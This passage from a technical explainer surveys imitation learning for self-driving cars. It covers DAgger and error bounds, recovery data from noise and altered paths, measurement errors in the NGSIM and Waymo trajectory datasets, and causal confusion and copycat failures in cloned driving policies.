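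3. The new pairs of observations and actions join all the earlier data.
4. Behaviour cloning on the whole collection produces the next policy.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

If the policy drifts towards the edge of the road in one round, the next training set includes the demonstrator's correction for that position. In the kart game, with one lap of new data per round, the policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

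Measuring $\varepsilon$ on the policy's own drives gives the better bound. Suppose the demonstrator makes all $T$ decisions of a drive, and the policy then takes them over one at a time, from first to last. Each handover adds cost only if the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator at that point. If one such action can add at most $u$ to the total cost when the demonstrator drives from then on, the $T$ handovers together add at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows in proportion to the length of the drive.

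If a good driver can make up for any mistake at a cost of 5, the 30-second example gives 5 × 300 × 0.001 = 1.5 instead of 90. The advantage depends on $u$ being small. Ross and colleagues note that $u$ can be as large as $T$ in the worst case, which makes the bound quadratic again. A driver can easily correct a small drift in an empty lane but can't undo pulling out in front of a lorry.

The linear bound also requires a low error rate on the policy's own drives, which DAgger guarantees only under further conditions. It must run for enough rounds, and its learning method must do nearly as well over all of them as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. That best policy must also fit the collected data well, including data from the awkward positions. Bagnell writes that formal results exist only for simpler predictors such as linear models, but that the approach often works without them.

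On real roads, DAgger would require a half-trained policy to drive while a person kept indicating how they would steer. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) names manual labelling as the main limit on scaling DAgger. Developers therefore mostly run it in simulators, with a program as the demonstrator. But the program may have information that the policy lacks. If it brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, it teaches the policy to brake for no visible reason. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) restricts the program's field of view to match the policy's. It also changes when the program takes over and considers a wider range of corrections. The resulting policy's driving score was 5.0 points higher than that of SimLingo, an existing end-to-end model.

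### When behaviour cloning avoids the penalty

Later theory shows that compounding depends on how one counts the data. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, start from a recent guarantee for cloned policies. Up to logarithmic factors, the policy falls short of the demonstrator by at most

$$\frac{R \log B}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $B$ the number of candidate policies and $R$ the highest total reward that a drive can earn. The length of the drive does not appear separately. The guarantee does not contradict the quadratic bound, since both multiply the chance of making any mistake during a drive by the most that a mistake can cost. Ross and Bagnell start from an error rate per decision, so the chance can rise to $T\varepsilon$. The newer analysis starts from whole demonstrations, and the chance falls as their number grows, however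 long each one is.

By this count, no interactive method can beat behaviour cloning in general. Li and Zhang reply that a developer pays for labels on individual moments, not only for whole drives. They prove that a variant of DAgger that uses one label per round needs fewer labels than cloning if mistakes are easy to recover from and an interactive label does not cost much more than an ordinary one. On several simulated robot tasks, the variant matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

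These guarantees fit driving poorly. They assume that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and that one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly. Human drivers vary, and a network that outputs a steering angle will practically never reproduce the recorded one exactly, so under the strict definition of a mistake it makes one at almost every decision.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which a policy's error while acting exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even though small disturbances die out by themselves and the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably. The demonstrations fit two different systems equally well, and the corrections that steady one destabilise the other.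 The result holds for any smooth, deterministic policy, whether it comes from behaviour cloning or offline reinforcement learning.

It is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways around it. One is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at once instead of reacting at every step. A driving policy that outputs a path of several seconds does something similar, but loses much of the effect if it replaces the path every tenth of a second. If disturbances can grow by themselves, no change to the policy or the training method is enough, and the data must change. Plain cloning can then work well if the demonstrations vary enough around the usual course.

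### Recovery data without a live demonstrator

Engineers were widening the range of situations in their training data long before this theory existed. According to *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), PilotNet's developers added artificially shifted and rotated camera views. If an image makes the car appear too far left, its label steers the car back to the right. The network thus learns corrections the driver never had to make, although the altered image only approximates what a camera would have recorded from that position.

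Another method, DART, adds noise to the demonstrator's controls during recording. The noise pushes the car off course, and the demonstrator's response becomes part of the data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that noise of a fixed size can keep errors from growing exponentially without repeated queries to the demonstrator, as long as the demonstrator can recover from the disturbances. The noise produces examples in the directions in which errors would otherwise grow. On a simulated running robot, it worked about as well as the iterative methods. On a simulated humanoid it was more reliable, partly because DAgger collected data from poor early policies. Random steering noise is acceptable in a simulator or on a closed track, but hardly with a human driver in traffic.

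At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018, *ChauffeurNet*) altered the recordings afterwards. They had about 60 days of continuous driving, but a policy trained on it by pure cloning would still get stuck behind a parked car or hit it. The policy's input was a drawing of the scene from above, with boxes for other road users, so a program could easily redraw the scene with the ego vehicle somewhere else. For each altered example, the program moved the car by up to half a metre in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth path from the original start, through the new position, to the original end, so the second half of the path gave the policy an example of recovering from an error.

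The program discarded paths that bent too sharply. Altered examples counted a tenth as much as real ones, so that the policy would not learn to swerve. Bansal and colleagues deliberately kept altered paths that hit other cars or left the road, because they had added penalties for both outcomes to the training and the real recordings contained no collisions from which the policy could learn.

They then tested five versions in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each situation:

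| Version | Recovered from a bad position before a curve | Hit a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | About half |
| Altered paths added | Half | About half |
| Penalties also added | Half | About half |
| Penalties, with imitation at half weight | All | About half |
| Penalties, with imitation switched off for a random half of examples | All | 10 percent |

Even the plain version was trained with the car's past motion hidden in half of its examples, to guard against causal confusion (learning a cue that merely accompanies the driver's action). All five versions handled simple lane-following and stop signs well. Altered paths alone raised recovery from none of the variations to half, the ones with lower starting speeds. The rest of the improvement in the table came from changing how much weight the training gave to imitation, so the data does not account for all of it.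 The last version was not the best at everything. When it came up behind a slow car, it twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

Plain cloning had smaller path errors than the last version on 10,000 ordinary recorded examples, but drove far worse in simulation. A developer who relied on that open-loop test would have rejected the recovery data. The last version also drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues wrote that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

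Camera images are harder to redraw than an overhead view. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs recorded scenes in three dimensions and renders them from positions up to 2 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead or behind. Other cars react to the ego vehicle's new position. The paper compares two ways to generate the correct response without a human demonstrator. One searches recorded human paths for the best match that leads back to the original course. The other uses a rule-based planner that is given the position of everything in the scene, and it produced more useful data.

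Adding these scenes to about 100,000 real ones raised scores by up to 2.9 points on navtest, a broad set of real scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, and by up to 8.6 points on navhard, a harder set. Most navhard scenes are rendered with the same technique, so training on similar images may explain part of the larger gain. *RAP* (2025) reports strong closed-loop results with simple computer drawings instead, and argues that recovery training does not need photorealism.

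### A 2026 test on the policy's own errors

Training on altered paths requires guessing where the policy will go wrong. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this with training on the positions that the policy actually reached. They started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, and trained it on human driving logs, including 70,000 examples seen from altered positions up to a metre off course. In 433 reconstructed scenes, the resulting policy left the road or its route 56 times.

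They then ran a form of DAgger with no human in the loop. The policy drove through separate training scenes, and a program with access to the map calculated a path that would return it to the route within two to three seconds. If no such path was gentle enough, the example had no target path, only penalties for coming too close to obstacles or the road edge. After five rounds, the policy left the road or its route an average of 16 times in the 433 scenes, across three training runs. Without the correction examples, it did almost as badly as before, so extra training does not explain the gain. The final training took about one hour on a single graphics processor, and the whole process, including the drives, took about 36 hours.

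Gao and colleagues also used the 433 scenes to choose their method, so the figure of 16 probably makes it look somewhat better than it is. An earlier version placed third in a public competition with hidden test scenes, which suggests that most of the improvement is real. The result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' proof that noise can be enough, because that proof concerns noise in the controls, which makes the demonstrator respond to each new position. The altered examples in the logs changed the car's position but kept the recorded path as the target.

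The corrections applied almost entirely to steering. No target path required the policy to slow down, and a separate rule-based layer limited speed using openpilot's estimate of the car ahead. The policy was at fault for a front collision in 15 scenes before the five rounds and in 15 after them.

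## Measurement errors in recorded vehicle motion

Behaviour cloning treats a car's recorded path as correct, but the path is an estimate that software computes from sensor signals in several steps. Each step can change what the car appears to have done. Researchers have checked for such errors in two widely used datasets, NGSIM and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Wang and colleagues both class as environment data. Cameras on tall buildings recorded the best-known part of NGSIM in 2005, and Waymo's own cars recorded the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

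### From sensor signals to a trajectory

A trajectory is a list of a vehicle's positions, often ten per second. When a camera or lidar observes the vehicle from outside, software usually builds the trajectory in four steps:

1. Detection locates the vehicle in each image or scan. Shadows and other vehicles can distort its apparent outline. With a camera on a tall building, the software usually treats everything in the image as lying flat on the road, so the top of a lorry seems farther away than it is.
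2. Tracking links the detections of one vehicle over time. It can lose a vehicle or confuse two. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) shows a case in NGSIM where the tracker mistook one vehicle for another after a lane change.
3. Smoothing averages neighbouring values to remove jitter, but it can also remove real movements.
4. Differentiation calculates speed from the change in position, and acceleration from the change in speed. It magnifies any jitter that remains.

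The ego vehicle has its own motion sensors, so its recorded path does not depend on detection and tracking. However, researchers often calculate its actions from its logged states, as Guillen-Perez did, so differentiation still affects them. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), actions calculated this way reproduced the logged paths with a mean error of one millimetre when replayed in a simulator. This shows that the actions match the log, but any false jolt in the log will also appear in the actions.

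### How differentiation magnifies noise

Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, calculate acceleration from three neighbouring positions:

$$a(t) = \frac{x(t+dt) - 2x(t) + x(t-dt)}{dt^2}$$

Suppose each position has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, independent of the errors before and after it, and the positions are 0.1 s apart. The variances of independent errors add up, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient, which gives 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. The standard deviation of the acceleration is therefore

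$$\sigma_a = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma_x}{dt^2} = \frac{2.449 \times 0.1\ \text{m}}{(0.1\ \text{s})^2} \approx 24.5\ \text{m/s}^2$$

An emergency stop on dry asphalt reaches about 8 m/s², so the noise in acceleration is about three times as large as the hardest real braking. If a car drives at a constant 15 m/s and just one recorded position is 10 centimetres too far forward, the record shows the car accelerating at 10 m/s², braking at 20 m/s² and accelerating at 10 m/s² again, at three successive moments. Speed is less sensitive, and the same position noise produces speed errors with a standard deviation of about 0.7 m/s.

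Errors in real trajectories are rarely independent. If every position is 10 centimetres too far forward, the speeds and accelerations are still correct. The figure of 24.5 m/s² therefore applies only to errors that change at random from one moment to the next.

### How smoothing hides hard braking

Thiemann and colleagues reduced the noise by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights shrink by a factor of about 2.7 for every $T$ seconds of separation. They chose a $T$ of 0.5 s for positions, 1 s for speeds and 4 s for accelerations. As they increased $T$, the variance of the accelerations fell steeply because the noise was disappearing, then levelled off once $T$ reached about 4 s.

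These values may suit studying freeway traffic as a whole, but they flatten short events. Suppose a driver brakes at 8 m/s² for one second to avoid a collision. With a $T$ of 4 s, the smoothed record shows a peak of only about 1 m/s², as if the driver had eased off the accelerator. Because the average includes later values, the record also shows the car slowing at about 0.3 m/s² four seconds before the driver touched the brake. A policy that copied this example would learn to slow slightly before the hazard appeared and to brake gently once it did.

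The order in which software smooths positions and calculates speeds also matters. If it smooths first, a steadily accelerating car gets a false change of speed near the start and end of its record, where there are fewer neighbouring points to average. This error affects a larger share of each record in datasets of short clips. In tests on artificial trajectories with added noise, Thiemann and colleagues got closer to the original motion by differentiating before smoothing.

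### NGSIM and its reconstruction

NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation) was a US government programme to record every vehicle on short stretches of road. For its I-80 dataset, seven cameras on a 30-storey building in Emeryville, California, filmed about 500 metres of freeway for three 15-minute periods. The Federal Highway Administration's 2006 fact sheet, *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset*, described the NGSIM datasets as the most detailed and accurate field data of their kind. Researchers later used them in hundreds of studies.

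Thiemann and colleagues soon found that about a tenth of the accelerations in the I-80 dataset, and in a similar one from the US-101 freeway, were above 3 m/s² or below −3 m/s². The speeds also clustered around certain values, as if all drivers preferred the same few speeds and accelerated or braked hard to switch between them.

Punzo, Borzacchiello and Ciuffo (2011), in *On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy*, designed tests of how abruptly acceleration changed, how rapidly the signals fluctuated, and whether the records were consistent, and applied them to all the NGSIM datasets. For example, a car's speeds should add up to the distance it travelled, and it should never overlap the car ahead. Punzo (2014), in *Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns*, summarises the main result, which is that 4.0 to 12.4 percent of pairs of leading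 and following vehicles had physically impossible spacing. In the first I-80 period, about 7 percent of vehicles had a negative gap to the car ahead at some point, and 7 percent of accelerations were below −5 m/s².

Tests like these catch only implausible values. *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories* (Coifman and Li, 2022) looks for the remaining errors by comparing NGSIM trajectories with the video. The method takes the strip of pixels along one lane from each frame and places the strips side by side, so that each vehicle appears as a sloping band. It then shifts each strip by the distance the vehicle had travelled according to its NGSIM trajectory. A correct trajectory makes the band straight and horizontal, and any error makes it wobble. One lorry's recorded position differed from the video by between −1.2 and +7.3 metres within a single camera's view. Its recorded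 speed changed in steps, with zero acceleration most of the time and large peaks in between. The corrected speed varied smoothly, like that of an instrumented car in similar traffic.

Some of the errors came from the joins between camera views. NGSIM's researchers had assumed that neighbouring views met exactly, but most overlapped, in one case by 2.1 metres, so the trajectories included the same piece of road twice. A car moving at 10 m/s would appear to move at 20 m/s for about a fifth of a second, the time it takes to cross 2.1 metres. *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras* (Coifman and Li, 2024) found false peaks in the median speed near the camera boundaries in most lanes. The scale also differed by up to 5 percent between neighbouring cameras. More data from the same cameras would not average out these errors, because they recur at the same places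 for every driver.

Researchers disagreed about whether processing could repair the trajectories. In *Making NGSIM data usable for studies on traffic flow theory*, Montanino and Punzo removed the extreme values, rebuilt the missing stretches and filtered out the remaining noise. A later version also required the rebuilt path to cover the right distance, stay within what a car can physically do and keep a possible gap to the car ahead. Lane changes made the positions of different vehicles interdependent, in one case across 53 vehicles. In *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, Coifman and Li (2017) concluded that no cleaning of the published trajectories could correct the errors. Their 2024 work therefore includes new trajectories for the first I-80 period, tracked by hand from the original video. The new set covers 14 percent more distance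 and adds 472 vehicles to the original 2,034. They handled stops separately because ordinary filters blur the moment when a car stops or sets off.

The errors affected traffic models less than their size might suggest. Punzo fitted the same models of driver behaviour to the raw and the reconstructed I-80 data. The parameters for following another car barely changed, but those for changing lanes did. A car-following model cannot reproduce violent jumps in speed, so it filters many of them out. He still needed workarounds to fit the model to the raw data, because of the negative gaps. He cites an earlier experiment that found a significant effect on car-following models, but it used artificial noise that was independent from moment to moment. The I-80 errors were not independent. Their standard deviation was about 0.5 metres, and independent errors of that size would have produced acceleration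 noise of over 120 m/s².

*Trajectory data reconstruction and simulation-based validation against macroscopic traffic patterns* (Montanino and Punzo, 2015) concludes that trajectory accuracy affects how driver models behave in simulation, mainly through lane changes.

### Waymo's recordings compared with helicopter video

Newer datasets are recorded with better sensors but can be harder to check. The software behind the Waymo Open Motion Dataset estimates a vehicle's position at any moment partly from later sensor data. This reduces noise and produces smooth tracks, but the dataset comes with no error figures. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared the dataset with their own recordings of driverless robotaxis. In January 2023 they followed the cars through Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona, in a helicopter with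 an 8K camera, flying at about 150 metres.

They first measured the accuracy of their own trajectories. They marked 40 points along a 2.2-kilometre road, noted by hand when vehicles passed them, and checked 60 of the distances their software had calculated. The errors roughly followed a normal distribution, with a mean of 0.28 metres and a standard deviation of 1.08 metres along the road, and 0.01 and 0.53 metres across it. This implies that errors in the gap between two cars have a standard deviation of about 1.5 metres. Dividing the distance errors by the elapsed time gave a standard deviation of 0.06 m/s for errors in speed along the road.

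They then compared three kinds of manoeuvre:

| Manoeuvre | Phoenix cases | Waymo dataset cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at a green light, robotaxi behind human driver | 7 | 169 | Shorter headways in Phoenix (p < 0.001) |
| Starting at a green light, human behind human | 110 | 1,788 | No significant difference (p = 0.125) |
| Starting at a green light, human behind robotaxi | 10 | 73 | No significant difference (p = 0.172) |
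| Stopping behind another car | 38 | 775 | Mean distance 0.223 higher between datasets than within Waymo's (p < 0.0001) |
| Changing lanes | 13 | 200 | Mean distance 0.180 higher between datasets than within Waymo's (p = 0.0086) |

Zhang and colleagues measured the headway at green lights, which is the time between one car and the next leaving the queue. They read the Phoenix headways directly from the video, to within about a tenth of a second. The robotaxis there left about two seconds after the car ahead, sooner than in any of the 169 cases in the Waymo dataset. For human drivers, they also used a larger study from 2005, which had measured headways from video at three American junctions. The mean headway for the second car in the queue was 2.31 s in that study and 2.89 s in the Waymo dataset. For the sixth car, the means were 1.86 s and 2.21 s. The Waymo mean was significantly higher at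 every position from the second car to the sixth.

For stops behind another car, they first calculated how often each combination of gap, speed and relative speed in the Waymo dataset was followed by every other combination a tenth of a second later. Based on these frequencies, the average step had a probability of 0.75 in the Waymo dataset and 0.63 in Phoenix. They considered this difference inconclusive, but five of the 38 Phoenix stops had average step probabilities below 0.3, which they took as a clear departure from Waymo's pattern. The method may account for part of the difference, since the frequencies came from the Waymo stops and only the Phoenix values were spread over several combinations to allow for measurement error, which tends to lower the step probabilities.

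The distances in the table measure how different two manoeuvres are, after stretching or compressing time so that a late reaction does not count as a different manoeuvre. To correct for error in the Phoenix data, Zhang and colleagues added known amounts of noise, recorded how much the distances grew and extrapolated back to zero noise. This correction may be too small, because about half of the intervals used to estimate the speed error were longer than 45 seconds, so the error at a single moment could be well above 0.06 m/s. The p-values also look too low, because the test treats 29,450 distances between the two sets of stops as separate observations, although they come from only 38 Phoenix stops, each compared with all 775 Waymo stops.

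Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Waymo dataset underrepresents short headways and sharp decelerations. The evidence on headways is more direct than the evidence on decelerations, although the robotaxi result is based on seven cases. The distances show that the stops differed, but they don't show that the Phoenix cars braked harder.

The cause of the difference between the Waymo and Phoenix trajectories is uncertain. The Waymo trajectories come from several cities and date from before 2021, while the Phoenix ones come from one area and were recorded two or more years later. The robotaxis' software had changed in the meantime, and the sensors and processing were different. Smoothing may have removed hard braking from the Waymo dataset, or the newer robotaxis may have driven less cautiously. Only simultaneous recordings of the same cars could distinguish between these explanations.

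### Missing traffic lights

The Waymo dataset also has large gaps in its record of traffic lights. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that 71.7 percent of the signal states in more than 360,000 scenarios with signals were unknown or missing, mainly because the recording car's cameras capture only the lights that face it. Some of the recorded states are wrong. In one scenario, several cars cross the stop line at speed while the data show a red light.

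Yan and colleagues filled in missing traffic-light states from how vehicles moved. If cars approach the stop line without slowing, the light is probably green, and if they brake to a stop, it is probably red. Their program then chooses the combination of lights closest to these estimates that a standard American signal controller allows. On a simulated junction with many missing states and some wrong ones, it got 96 to 98 percent of the states right, though they had tuned it on the same simulation. In the Waymo dataset, using the program's states reduced the estimated rate of red-light running from 15.7 to 2.9 percent.

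That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method infers the lights from the same movements that the check uses. The method could even relabel a real red-light violation as a legal crossing. Its estimate for each moment also uses the cars' movements up to a second later, so a policy that received the repaired lights as an input could get a hint that no real traffic light provides about what the driver was about to do.

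Without the repair, a policy might not learn why other drivers behave as they do. The state of the recording car's own traffic light is usually known, but the light that stopped oncoming traffic might not be. This matters more if a researcher uses one of the other vehicles as the ego vehicle, since that car might stop at a junction for no recorded reason.

### What a policy or traffic model would misjudge

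These studies measured errors in trajectories and signals, and Punzo's also measured their effect on traffic models. None trained a driving policy on both flawed and repaired versions of the same recordings, so the effects of these errors on policies are inferred.

Random noise in the recorded actions is probably the least harmful error. If it averages zero in every situation, a policy can still learn the right average response from enough examples. Noise in the inputs does not average out this way. Suppose closing speeds in a dataset have a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and position noise adds an error with the standard deviation of 0.7 m/s calculated earlier. A straight line fitted to the drivers' braking against measured closing speed would then have only two thirds of the true slope. A policy with this slope would brake too weakly for a given closing speed if its sensors were better than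 those that recorded the dataset.

Smoothing has a more consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues expect models fitted to smoothed trajectories to understate how much acceleration, accepted gaps and reaction times vary. A policy that copied the long headways in the Waymo dataset would also start slowly at green lights, which is more a nuisance than a danger.

Understated braking is more dangerous, especially if developers use the data to model other traffic in a simulator. Suppose smoothing has reduced the hardest braking in a dataset from 8 to 4 m/s². The ego vehicle follows another car at 15 m/s, needs one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². In the simulator, a gap of just over 4 metres is always enough to avoid a collision. If a real driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 15 metres. A policy that keeps a gap of 6 metres could therefore pass every simulated test and still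 hit a car that makes an emergency stop on a real road.

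## False cues from the car's own speed and past actions

A policy can learn to drive badly even from accurate recordings of a good driver. In nearly every frame where a recorded car is stationary, the driver is keeping it stationary. A network that receives the car's speed can therefore predict the driver's action well without using the camera, by learning not to accelerate when the speed is zero. If a policy that has learned this rule stops at a red light, it stays there after the light turns green. This is an example of causal confusion, because zero speed accompanies the driver's decision to wait but does not cause it.

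Suppose a program stops a simulated car at 100 red lights for 20 seconds each. At ten frames a second, the dataset has 20,000 frames with a speed of zero. The program presses the accelerator as soon as the light turns green, and the car needs two frames to start moving.

| Light | Accelerator released | Accelerator pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 19,800 frames | 0 frames |
| Green | 0 frames | 200 frames |

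A policy that never accelerates from zero speed is wrong in 200 of these 20,000 frames, or 1 percent. A policy that responds to the light is wrong only when it misreads the colour, but the light may cover only a few pixels, and a half-trained network that misreads it in 2 percent of frames is wrong 400 times. Behaviour cloning therefore favours the zero-speed rule, even though a car following that rule would never move again after stopping, whereas one that reads the light would drive off at green with an occasional false start.

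Recording ten times as many stops would multiply every number in the table by ten, so the zero-speed rule would still be wrong in 1 percent of frames. The extra data would help only if it made the network better at reading the light.

### How more input can worsen driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on the whole image can learn to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings almost perfectly. But when the policy drives, the light comes on only after the car has started braking, so the policy has no cue to start. A network trained with the dashboard masked has to rely on what is in the road, such as a pedestrian, and it drives better even though it has less information.

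De Haan and colleagues' example is imagined, but they also reprint results from a driving experiment by Dequan Wang, Coline Devin and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The experiment compared two policies with the same architecture, only one of which received the car's past positions. The policy with past positions predicted unseen demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. Yet it drove little more than half as far and needed 2.94 interventions on average, against 1.30 for the other. These results are consistent with causal confusion but don't prove it, because they don't show which cue the policy used.

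De Haan and colleagues tested the idea more directly by adding a false cue. In three Atari games, they printed the player's previous action as a small symbol on the screen. They also gave the previous action to policies in two simulated control tasks, a car on a hill and a hopping robot. The policies that received this cue needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did.

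Recordings alone cannot show whether the dashboard light causes braking, because the two always occur together. De Haan and colleagues therefore intervene, by letting policies that rely on different cues act and comparing the results:

1. They list the variables in the observation. If these are the dashboard light, the distance to the pedestrian and the car's speed, there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of causes.
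2. They train one network on the recordings, hiding a random set of variables in each example and giving the network a list of the visible ones. This produces a policy for each of the eight sets.
3. They run policies for different sets and record the total reward of each run.
4. They estimate how much each variable raises or lowers the reward, and try the more promising sets more often.

Policies that rely on the dashboard light would hit pedestrians and receive little reward, so the method would drop that variable. In a second version, a demonstrator labels the situations in which the candidate policies disagree most. On the two control tasks, the first version found the true causes within tens of runs. It also recovered much of the lost performance in the Atari games, where a separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 variables.

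De Haan and colleagues did not test the method on driving. On a public road, the third step would put policies that ignore pedestrians in control of a car, so it would have to take place in a simulator.

### Training on 2 to 100 hours of driving

Codevilla and colleagues measured the stopped-car problem in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and named it the inertia problem. They collected more than 400 hours of driving and filtered out simulation failures, duplicates and some unusual cases to produce CARLA100, a 100-hour dataset. All of it comes from one town with 2.9 kilometres of road, in four kinds of weather.

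The demonstrator program drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and about 15 km/h in turns, slowed for pedestrians within 15 metres, and stopped if one came within 5 metres. It never overtook or changed lanes. For part of the time, noise pushed the steering off course, as in DART, so the data included some examples of recovery. The results therefore cannot be due to poor human driving or a complete lack of recovery examples.

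Codevilla and colleagues also built a closed-loop test called NoCrash. Its three tasks are driving on empty streets, in regular traffic and in dense traffic, with 25 routes each. A policy succeeds on a route if it reaches the destination in time without a significant collision. Running a red light does not end the drive. Each task has four conditions: the training town and weather, new weather only, a new town only, and both new.

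The researchers trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of data, four times for each amount. Policies trained on only 10 hours performed best in most scenarios, especially in dense traffic and unfamiliar conditions. The researchers attributed a failed drive to the inertia problem if the policy had not used the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data.

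A more detailed breakdown compares 10 and 100 hours:

| Task and conditions | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Out of time, 10 h | Out of time, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, training town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| Empty, new town | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| Empty, new town and weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |
| Regular traffic, training town and weather | 83% | 87% | 0.3% | 3% |
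| Regular traffic, new town and weather | 57% | 43% | 6% | 28% |

The damage was greatest when both the town and the weather were new. On empty streets in these conditions, the 100-hour policy ran out of time on 42 percent of drives. It had no other road users to wait for, and it was probably not waiting for red lights either, since it ran 78 percent of them, compared with 64 percent for the 10-hour policy. In the training conditions, however, more data reduced red-light violations from 47 to 27 percent.

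More data did not always lower the success rate. In the new town with familiar weather, the 100-hour policy did better on empty streets. Each figure in the table is an average of three test runs, apparently with one trained policy for each amount of data, so chance differences between policies may explain part of the gaps.

Codevilla and colleagues initialised these networks with weights from a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. When they used random initial weights instead, the networks trained on 100 hours of data had the highest success rates, though pre-trained networks did better with less data. Restart failures still increased with more data. The evidence that more data of this kind worsened the inertia problem is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worsened driving overall.

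They attribute this to the variety of the data growing more slowly than its volume. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, and the network fits these more and more closely at the expense of rare reactions. A smaller network they trained on CARLA100 mainly learned the stretches where the demonstrator was stopped at traffic lights.

As a remedy, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image. To do this, the image-processing part of the network has to pick up cues such as free space ahead, curves and traffic lights. The part that chooses the action can then use these cues and depends less on the measured speed.

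| Task | Training conditions, without → with speed prediction | New town and weather, without → with speed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92% → 97% | 66% → 90% |
| Regular traffic | 72% → 83% | 54% → 56% |
| Dense traffic | 28% → 42% | 13% → 24% |

Across all four conditions, the success rate rose in eleven of twelve comparisons and fell in one, from 98 to 96 percent on empty streets in new weather. Some policies still failed to restart, and Codevilla and colleagues wrote that speed prediction was not a final solution.

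Chance also had a large effect. The researchers trained the same network on the same data twelve times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the examples. They estimated the variation in success rates at 23 percent on empty streets, 26 percent in regular traffic and 42 percent in dense traffic. Pre-training reduced these figures to 4, 12 and 38 percent. In one pair of policies, the first was more likely to hit the car ahead, while the second often stopped in harmless situations and ran out of time. A developer who trains only one policy could therefore miss the inertia problem or overestimate it.

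Codevilla and colleagues also observed, without giving figures, that the policies reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were more common in the training data. This suggests that the policies had partly learned to recognise particular cars rather than obstacles in general.

### Repeating the previous action

A policy that receives several past images can infer the car's motion from them, so removing the speed from the input does not remove the false cue. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the resulting failure the copycat problem. The policy repeats its previous action instead of responding to the road.

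In the traffic-light example, repeating the previous action is wrong only in the frame where the program first presses the accelerator. That is 100 errors in 20,000 frames, or 0.5 percent, fewer than with the zero-speed rule. But when a policy that follows this rule drives the car, the previous action is its own, so the policy never switches from waiting to accelerating.

Wen and colleagues expect the problem when successive actions are very similar and the policy can work out earlier actions from its observations. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that steering and acceleration hardly changed from one frame to the next in 68.8 percent of CARLA100. They also took moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going, and replaced all the past images with copies of the current one,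 as if the car had been standing still. In 41 percent of these cases, the policy switched to stopping, although nothing on the road required it. This is better evidence of a false cue than a low success rate, because only the past images had changed.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give a rough condition for when training favours copying:

$$E_{\text{good}} > \varepsilon_{\text{change}}$$

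Here $E_{\text{good}}$ is the best-driving policy's error on the recordings, and $\varepsilon_{\text{change}}$ is the share of frames in which the action changes unexpectedly, with each such mistake counting as 1. In the traffic-light example, $E_{\text{good}}$ is 2 percent and $\varepsilon_{\text{change}}$ is 0.5 percent, so copying has the lower error on the recordings. The condition is incomplete, since a third policy might fit the data better than copying and also drive well.

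One remedy, from the 2020 paper, removes the information needed for copying the previous action. The first part of the network turns the observations into features, and the second part turns these into an action. A separate network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the features, while the first part learns to produce features that make this prediction fail.

Removing everything about the previous action would also remove information about the next one, because the two are usually similar. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the correct next action, so that training removes only what the features reveal about the previous action beyond what the next one already shows. They also penalize the network for passing on unnecessary detail. The method more than doubled the reward on a simulated walking task, but the paper did not test it on driving. When Chuang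 and colleagues later tried it in CARLA, it did slightly worse than plain cloning from several images.

The 2021 remedy changes the weight of the training examples instead:

1. A small network learns to predict each action from earlier actions alone, without any images.
2. Its error in each frame shows how unexpected the demonstrator's action was.
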